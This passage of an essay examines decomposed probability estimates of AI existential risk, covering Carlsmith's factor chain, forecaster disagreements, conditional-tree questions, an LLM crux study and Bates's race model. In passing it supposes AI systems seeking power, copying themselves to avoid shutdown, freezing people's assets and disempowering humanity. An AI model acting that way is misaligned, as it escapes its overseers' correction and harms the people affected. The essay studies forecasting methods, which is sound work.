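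Thorstad's total is about 230,000 times lower than Carlsmith's. Replacing his figures for the difficulty of building safe systems and for permanent disempowerment with Carlsmith's would raise his total to 0.7%, which closes most of the gap. A reader deciding which of them is right can therefore concentrate on those two questions.

Readers can use logarithms to calculate how much each factor contributes to the spread. Among the nine reviewers with six numbers in the table, the difficulty of safety accounts for about 48% of the variation and disempowerment for about 36%, mostly because of Thorstad. Without him, those two factors account for about a quarter each, the arrival of the systems for about 20%, the $1 trillion of damage for about 17%, and incentives for less than 2%. Settling any one factor would therefore leave most of the spread among the other eight reviewers in place.

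Readers can also find mistakes in the individual figures. The second anonymous reviewer put the chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe far below 0.1%, while everyone else who answered gave at least 50%. The reviewer may have misread the question. Correcting that answer would still leave a low total, because they also thought disempowerment very unlikely. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% as his total. The reviewers didn't have to calculate their totals from the factors, and he was among those who worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, so he may have trusted his direct judgement more than the product.

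Some of the disagreements are over moral questions rather than forecasts. Aschenbrenner gave the last factor only 50% because he thought that AI systems beyond human correction would probably have values only slightly different from ours, and perhaps better ones. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, separates arguments about AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. Carlsmith's first factor is mainly factual, so evidence about AI progress could settle it, but that evidence couldn't settle his last factor, which is largely moral.

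### Questions that might change people's minds

The reviewers worked separately, and nobody asked them to resolve their differences. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023, in which two opposing groups tried to resolve theirs.

The researchers recruited 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned that it would. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, discussed it online and in video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their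 estimates, three attributed the change to the attention AI risk had received since the release of GPT-4 rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

Both groups also looked for "cruxes", questions with answers by 2030 that would change their estimates of the risk. One of the report's examples is a participant who puts the risk at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance of happening. If the event happens, the participant's estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7%. The weighted average of the two is still 25%:

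0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

The researchers compared the value of each question with the value of an oracle's answer on whether AI would cause the catastrophe. For at least half the people in each group, they found a question worth at least 5% to 10% as much as the oracle's answer.

The questions did much less to bring the groups together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

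Part of the explanation is mathematical. Suppose a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and a concerned expert who puts it at 25% both think there is a 20% chance that METR will find these abilities.

| | Sceptic | Concerned expert | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1% | 25% | 24 points |
| If METR finds the abilities | 3.4% | 40% | 36.6 points |
| If it doesn't | 0.4% | 21.25% | 20.85 points |

The average gap after the answer is 0.2 × 36.6 + 0.8 × 20.85 = 24 points, the same as before. Learning whether an event happens can narrow the disagreement between two coherent people on average only if they give the event different probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly says in its summary that if one question could be expected to settle most of a dispute, the two sides would already disagree less.

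The project was better at showing where the two groups disagreed. Both thought it likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in every field, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Sceptics would learn most from demonstrations of harmful power-seeking and from the development of lethal technologies, and concerned participants from progress in making AI safe. Near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, would change few minds.

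The groups' forecasts were closer over a thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. But the median sceptic expected AI to displace humanity as the main force shaping the future in 2450, compared with 2045 for the median concerned participant.

Concerned and sceptical participants also disagreed about decomposition itself. The concerned were more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting. Being able to change the factors won't by itself persuade someone who thinks long arguments about the future are usually wrong. One reader of the institute's summary suggested that people predicting a break with history need a long argument, whereas sceptics can point to precedent. Another replied that needing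 a long argument was no reason to trust it.

The participants were a small group chosen because they disagreed, so the 5% figure may not apply to other people or to better questions. Their lack of agreement was not unusual for the subject. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, reported that in the institute's earlier tournament, neither specialists nor superforecasters materially changed the other group's views in four months of discussion.

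### Conditional trees

The institute also tried a way of generating better questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would reduce the human population to below 5,000 by 2100, then named events that would greatly change that estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening. Some events could depend on earlier ones, which produced a branching tree. Unlike the factors in Carlsmith's chain, these events didn't have to be steps towards the catastrophe. For example, the tree could include a successful safety test because it would lower the estimate.

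The researchers turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how they would change their estimate of the risk if it did or didn't happen. The researchers then compared some of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the platforms' questions.

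Even the best questions weren't very informative. The top one, whether AI will cause large-scale deaths by 2050 without an effective response, was 6.3% as informative as a perfect answer about extinction. The next best, at 3.6%, was about events by 2030 such as AI systems freezing assets that affect at least 1% of a country's people for over a year. The best question from the platforms reached only 0.3%. These percentages come from only eight people, who made very quick judgements about unlikely events.

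The percentages can't be added together to find out how much all the questions would reveal. An AI system that freezes people's assets is probably more likely in a world where AI also causes many deaths, so the second answer would partly repeat the first. The institute acknowledges that it didn't measure such connections in the adversarial collaboration either.

Readers can examine much of this work themselves. In Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), the public can forecast extinction given each of four of the most informative events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* lists the individual conditional forecasts from the earlier project under aliases, so a critic can exclude the forecasts of sceptics or experts they distrust and recalculate the results.

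### Whether forecasters can name what matters

All of this assumes that forecasters know which facts their estimates depend on. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, October 2026) tested this assumption with language models.

They had models forecast each event many times, then compared pairs of forecasts to find factual questions that the two answered differently and that could have changed the conclusion. They also asked a model to predict these questions beforehand. For a basketball game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one question the model predicted was whether free throws would be decisive. The forecasts actually disagreed about, among other things, whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

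Another model grouped questions that meant the same thing. The researchers then counted the groups that contained both predicted questions and questions from the actual forecasts. As a baseline, they shuffled the labels that marked each question as predicted or actual.

| Events | Groups with both kinds of question | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 59 basketball games | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| 15 events from Metaculus | 39.9% | 70.9% |

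A result below the baseline means the models tended to predict different kinds of questions from those on which their forecasts varied. Missing information can't explain the basketball result, because the model making the predictions had read all the scouting reports that the forecasts used. It could explain some of the Metaculus result, because the model saw only the question, while the forecasts drew on web searches. Asking for more specific questions reduced the basketball gap by about a third.

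The study mostly used small models. Reber and colleagues also counted every question equally, so the models may have missed mainly questions that made little difference. The method can't find an assumption that every forecast shares, because it looks only for disagreements. The study doesn't show that people have the same problem, but it is a reason not to assume that a forecaster's list of factors describes how they reached their answer. If Carlsmith's reviewers had answered his questions again a month later, the factors whose values had changed would have been better evidence of what their totals depended on than a list they wrote in advance.

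### What a table of factors hides

A reader can dispute every number in a table and still overlook a problem with its structure. Bates argued in a second essay that people had carefully criticised the values in models of AI risk but had paid much less attention to the models' structure.

Carlsmith's chain doesn't model when each step happens. Bates replaced it with a race between an AI catastrophe, some other disaster and a complete solution to AI safety. In his survey, the median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and the median date for a solution was 2060. If the model used only those medians, the solution would always come a few years too late. Bates instead drew dates at random from people's answers, so the solution sometimes came first. The risk of a catastrophe from AI outside human control fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. He kept the probability of each step fixed at its average,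 so the change in structure caused the drop.

Some of that reduction doesn't make humanity safer, because it comes from simulations in which another disaster happens first. Bates may also have counted the benefit of a solution twice, since people who estimated the chance that AI systems would do great damage might already have lowered their answers because they expected someone to solve the problem in time. He also treated the solution as a single event that removes all the risk. He claimed only that his model suited a question with a deadline, not that it was better than Carlsmith's in general. The example shows that a plausible change in structure can cut the estimated risk by a third without changing the probability of any step, but it doesn't establish that 6.7% is right.

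Another team rebuilt Carlsmith's chain in Analytica, a program for making visual models, and put it online with sliders for the six factors. Users can substitute any reviewer's answers and choose how to weight the chain against outside evidence, such as the record of past predictions about human extinction or new technologies. People who discussed the model at a workshop wanted to weight the two equally, which gave outside evidence more influence than the default did.

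If the chain gives 5% and someone thinks the outside evidence supports 1%, an equally weighted average is 3%. Cutting Carlsmith's 65% for $1 trillion of damage to 39% would have the same effect, but a table of six factors doesn't show the weight. The workshop participants also pointed out that safe AI systems could exist alongside dangerous ones even if safe systems were hard to build. A forecaster estimating the damage therefore has to average over worlds with and without safe systems to defend people, and a single percentage doesn't show how they did it.

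The Analytica model also shows that reporting only the median can exaggerate the importance of whether the chain lists conditions for catastrophe or for survival, which Soares and Carlsmith had argued about. Increasing the uncertainty around each factor reduced the median risk from 5% to about 0.75% but barely changed the mean. If the chain had listed conditions for survival instead, more uncertainty would have raised the median risk.

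Beliefs that affect several factors are just as hard to see. Carlsmith's reviewers tended to give high or low estimates on several factors at once, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that broad differences in outlook lay behind their participants' forecasts. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while concerned participants thought of the species that had died out after humans arrived. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. This could be because people defer to their peers, or because they expect their peers to respond to good new evidence.

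Shared beliefs also limit what a reader can learn by replacing one number. Someone who thinks safe systems are hard to build might raise Garfinkel's probability of that difficulty from 15% to 75%, which would raise his total from 0.4% to 2%. The new total is reasonable if he assumed that safety was hard when he gave 50% for damage and 30% for disempowerment. If his general optimism influenced those answers, the reader should raise them too, but the table doesn't show whether it did.

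An author can also adjust the factors until the product looks right. Suppose Carlsmith had wanted a total of 10%. He could have changed his first five factors from 65%, 80%, 40%, 65% and 40% to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%. No factor would move by more than 12 points, and each new figure would look as reasonable as the old one. There is no evidence that he did this. Doing so wouldn't necessarily be wrong, since a forecaster who notices a conflict with a direct estimate should reconsider the factors. But readers might then treat the product as independent support for the direct estimate, when the author had used that estimate to adjust the factors.

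### False precision

Critics of explicit probabilities worry that readers will take them for measurements. Multiplying rough numbers can produce a result that looks far more exact than any of them, such as Thorstad's total of 0.00002%. He gave the two factors he considered least likely chances of 0.1% and 0.5%. For something with no precedent, few people could reliably tell those chances from 1% and 5%. If he had used the higher figures, his total would have been a hundred times larger.

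A forecast can also mislead when it is reported without the wording of its question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts what percentage of the panel would say, by 2030, that progress in AI most closely matched a rapid scenario. The average answer was 23%. According to a reader's comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, its report originally presented this as the probability of rapid progress. But an expert could be certain that progress will be slower and still expect 23% of the panel to disagree. After outside criticism, the institute restored the original meaning in both the report and the announcement.

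The institute's research director, Ezra Karger, defends explicit numbers in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He argues that decision-makers already rely on forecasts without stating them. Participants in congressional hearings on AI, for example, assume that the risk is large enough to matter but rarely say how large they think it is. A published estimate might be wrong, but other people can say whether their own estimate is higher or lower and why.

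In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's median forecast was 20%, more than 150 times the sceptics' 0.12%. Yet many of the sceptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Both groups could have signed a statement calling the risk "high" without discovering how much they disagreed. A government comparing a safety measure's costs with its benefits would need to know whether the risk was nearer 0.12% or 20%. The difference wouldn't always matter, though. One sceptic thought governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance.

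The mistake about the expert panel is also a reason to use numbers, provided that authors publish the exact question. Critics could compare the 23% with the question's wording and show that the report had misdescribed the figure. If the report had said only that experts considered rapid progress "possible", nobody could have found an error. Replacing Thorstad's total with a word like "negligible" would hide the two judgements that produced it. It would be better to round the total, give a range and show the factors.

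### What to publish

The table lists what readers need to check a decomposed estimate, with examples for Carlsmith's chain.

| What to show | Example |
|---|---|
| A definition of each factor | One imagined future that counts as permanent disempowerment and one that narrowly doesn't |
| Conditional wording | "Suppose AI systems have already sought power and done over $1 trillion of damage. How likely are they to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently?" |
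| A range for each factor and for the total | 40% for disempowerment, with a note of which findings would move it to 15% or 70% |
| The assumed dependence between factors | Separate totals for a world where AI safety is hard and one where it is easy, with the probability of each |
| A direct estimate | The figure the author wrote down before estimating the factors, and the first value of any factor changed afterwards |
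| The result under another structure | A chain of conditions for survival, including the chance of surviving when some of them fail, or a race like Bates's |

Authors have to write down the direct estimate first, but they can add another structure at any time. If two reasonable structures give different answers, as Bates's did, reporting a risk of roughly 7% to 10% is more honest than reporting one answer to a decimal place.
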